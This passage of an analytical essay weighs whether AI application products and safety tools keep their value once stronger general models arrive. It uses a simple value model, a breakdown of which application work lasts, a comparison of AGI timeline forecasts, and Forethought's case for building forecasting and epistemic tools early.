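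The model is also crude in treating the loss of income as sudden, although customers usually take time to switch. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* calls the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them the "diffusion gap". It gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. If software customers are even partly as slow to switch, the formula underestimates what a project earns after a rival model arrives.

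### Which application work keeps its value

The share s depends on what customers pay for. A program that drafts replies to insurance claims includes several kinds of work, and a stronger model affects each differently.

| Kind of work | Example in the claims program | Effect of a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Patches for the model's weaknesses | Prompts that remind it to check the policy's dates | The new model may not need them |
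| Data access | A connection to the firm's policy and claims files | Still necessary, since a model can't use a file it can't open |
| Permissions | Rules on which staff may see medical reports | More important if the model also acts on what it reads |
| Testing | Past claims with replies that experienced staff approved | Useful again for each new model |
| Integration | Links to payment and letter systems | Still necessary, but cheaper for competitors to copy |
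| Accountability | Records of each decision and a contract that covers errors | Still necessary while regulators and customers want someone to answer for mistakes |
| User trust | A record of accurate replies over several years | Slow for a new competitor to build |

Medprompt and many of the 2024 coding harnesses belong in the first row. Patches can still be worth writing because they improve the product now, but a company should spend little on them and make them easy to remove. Microsoft's researchers tested the parts of Medprompt separately and found which ones o1-preview no longer needed. A company with a good set of past claims can test its own patches the same way.

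Data access probably keeps its value longest, because hospitals, banks and insurers have good reasons to keep their records private. Accountability is less secure, because it keeps its value only if the company accepts real responsibility, for instance by paying for wrongly refused claims. If the company only keeps a log that nobody reads, a competitor can easily do the same.

To estimate s, the company can ask what customers would still pay for if the best general model were free. If an insurer pays $10,000 a month for the claims program and would pay $4,000 for the connections, permissions and records alone, s is about 0.4. With a matching model due in 12 months on average, the illustrative project gains about 60.

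The share can be greater than 1. If the company puts the new model into its own product, the replies improve and customers may pay more, as Cursor's customers did while Cursor could buy better models from other companies.

### Model makers sell these things too

One objection is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell more than general-purpose models. They also sell coding tools to programmers and want businesses to connect their files directly to the assistants these companies make. An insurer could write down its claims procedure and give it to one of those assistants instead of buying a claims program.

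The objection is a good reason to lower s. If the model maker's version takes half of the $4,000 that would otherwise survive, s falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the project's expected gain falls from 60 to 13. The project would then lose money if it had fewer customers or were more expensive to build.

But a model maker is better placed to do some parts of this work than others. It can build one connection to a common document system and sell it to thousands of firms. It has much less reason to learn how one regional insurer's 30-year-old database records a water leak. It also has little reason to help customers switch to a competitor's model, but an independent company can offer that help.

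An independent company still needs a model to run on and can lose access to it, as when OpenAI decided to end Cursor's access. Supporting two suppliers from the start costs more, mainly in testing, but protects the part of the yield that would survive if the company kept its access to a model.

### How much the forecasts disagree

The rate h is the hardest input to estimate. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, differ by decades, partly because forecasters mean different things by the term, so they are a less useful starting point than they seem.

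The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, forecasts some of the earliest dates for advanced AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

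Their main reason was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR wouldn't be surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was therefore making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

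Their forecasts changed a lot during 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the dates little in August, but they came much closer in November.

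Other forecasts are much later. In a survey from April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform experts in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a person (Lee, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, 2026). Metaculus users give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026).

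The wording of a forecasting question can change the predicted date more than the choice of forecaster does. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on a December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which had 1,580 AI researchers in its final sample. They gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the same chance that it would be possible to automate every occupation only by 2098.

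If a forecast gives probability p that the model arrives within m months, the monthly rate is h = −ln(1 − p)/m. The table lists these rates, counting months from late 2026 and using the middle of the year for forecasts that name only a year. The last column gives the value of the illustrative project if nothing survives the model's arrival.

| Forecast | Chance and date | Average time to arrival | Project's value |
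|---|---|---|---|
| All white-collar work, high end (Lifland and colleagues) | 65% before 2028 | 13 months | −26 |
| All white-collar work, low end (Lifland and colleagues) | 35% before 2028 | 32 months | +61 |
| AGI on Metaculus (TechBullion) | 50% by 2033 | 9 years | +150 |
| 90% of knowledge-work jobs (Astral Codex Ten) | 50% by 2034 | 11 years | +156 |
| Every task (Portfolio) | 50% by 2042 | 22 years | +178 |
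| AGI, expert panel (Lee) | 50% by 2050 | 34 years | +185 |

The Metaculus and expert-panel dates are 17 years apart, but the gap changes the project's value by only 35 because both dates are well past its three-year life. The disagreement that matters is about the next three years. Assuming a constant monthly chance of AGI can also understate the early risk. Astral Codex Ten gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027 but only 50% by 2034, so the monthly chance is highest at the start, when AGI would reduce the project's value most.

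Organisations can't choose a forecast on past accuracy alone. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18.

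By contrast, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do at work. In internal company data, models completed 80% of tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates of these task lengths were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, who can be up to ten times slower than experts in the task's field.

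Todd and Naam could both be right if benchmark scores have risen faster than forecasters expected while ordinary work has proved harder for models than the benchmarks. Naam's figures are a reason for builders to try a new model on their own tasks before abandoning a product.

### A rate for one product

AGI forecasts probably give too low a value of h for most products, because a model can match a product long before it can do everything else. General models overtook Medprompt in about a year without being close to AGI. A better estimate comes from how long specialised systems in the same field have stayed ahead of general models.

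In forecasting, AI systems now match or beat the best humans on standard questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The best systems are usually specialised ones from start-ups such as FutureSearch and Mantic, but general models are only about six months behind.

A six-month lead isn't quite the same as an arrival rate of one in six months, because the start-ups can put each new general model into their own systems and may stay six months ahead for years, as long as they keep working. A company that built such a system once and never updated it would be close to the case in the top row of the first table, where the project loses 78 if nothing survives.

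When the rate is uncertain, a company should average the project's possible values, not the arrival times. If it thinks the average wait for a stronger model is equally likely to be 12 or 36 months, the project's value is −33 or +72, which averages to about +20. Using the midpoint of 24 months gives +33, which is too optimistic.

*Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it has no fallback when progress takes longer. In the illustrative project, raising s to a third avoids both problems. A company can raise s by choosing different work, but it has little control over when the next model arrives.

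### Building safety tools before the models are ready

People who want to build AI tools to make the world safer face the same choice. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues for starting early in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). The paper covers tools for understanding what is happening (such as forecasting systems), for negotiating and verifying agreements, and for addressing particular dangers (such as screening for dangerous pathogens).

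Forethought accepts that companies will build most valuable tools soon after it becomes possible. Extra effort might bring forward tools with an obvious market by only weeks or months, and less profitable ones by many months or even years. A few months can still matter if they change the order of events, for example if automated safety research starts working before AI becomes capable of what the research is meant to prevent.

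Forethought writes that a harness that improves a model's performance could be worthwhile even if the next generation makes it obsolete, provided that the improvement comes at a critical time or helps produce something lasting, such as good training data. This argument changes v, the monthly yield in the formula. With 12 months to arrival and s = 0, the illustrative project has an expected 6.7 useful months, so it breaks even if each month is worth 15 instead of 10.

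In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024), Lukas Finnveden discusses tools that improve how people find out what is true. He worries about work that doesn't last, and expects many short-run improvements to stop mattering within a couple of years, both because of Sutton's bitter lesson and because companies with far more money will work on the same problems, for instance by making agents better at long tasks.

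Finnveden therefore recommends work that benefits from more computing power and that industry has little reason to do. One example is software that writes forecasting questions about future events and later checks the answers. As models get cheaper, the same software can produce more questions for testing and training. He says building such software may be much easier with the next generation of models, which is a reason to build a small prototype first.

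Another of his examples is work that can't be left until a better model exists. To test long-range forecasting, researchers would like a capable model with no information from after a certain date, so they can ask it about later events whose outcomes are already known. That requires reliable dates for the training text, but old web pages often contain later edits that reveal those outcomes. One solution is to train a model on text in chronological order, but a company has to commit to that before an expensive run begins, and is unlikely to without smaller trials.

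Faster computers don't shorten the time it takes to build a track record either, such as the three years of accurate predictions a government might want before relying on a forecasting tool. Gottbrath and colleagues' reason for waiting doesn't apply here, because each month of delay in starting postpones the finish by a month. Forethought makes the related point that adoption may depend less on the model than on a usable interface, a trusted name or protection for private data.

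Developments in forecasting tools since 2024 partly support both essays. The specialised systems reached expert level first, but led by only about six months. Much testing remains to be done. About a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the economy, and the institute is now preparing a new benchmark for them. These questions matter most to a government choosing between policies.

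Starting early also has risks. Forethought warns that tools for coordination could help a small group seize power, and that tools for making binding commitments could make extortion easier. It also thinks people should postpone some current work until AI can do it cheaply. Sorting documents for a policy review can probably wait if nobody needs the result this year, but an agreement with a hospital to share infection data shouldn't, because it will take just as long to negotiate whichever model is available.
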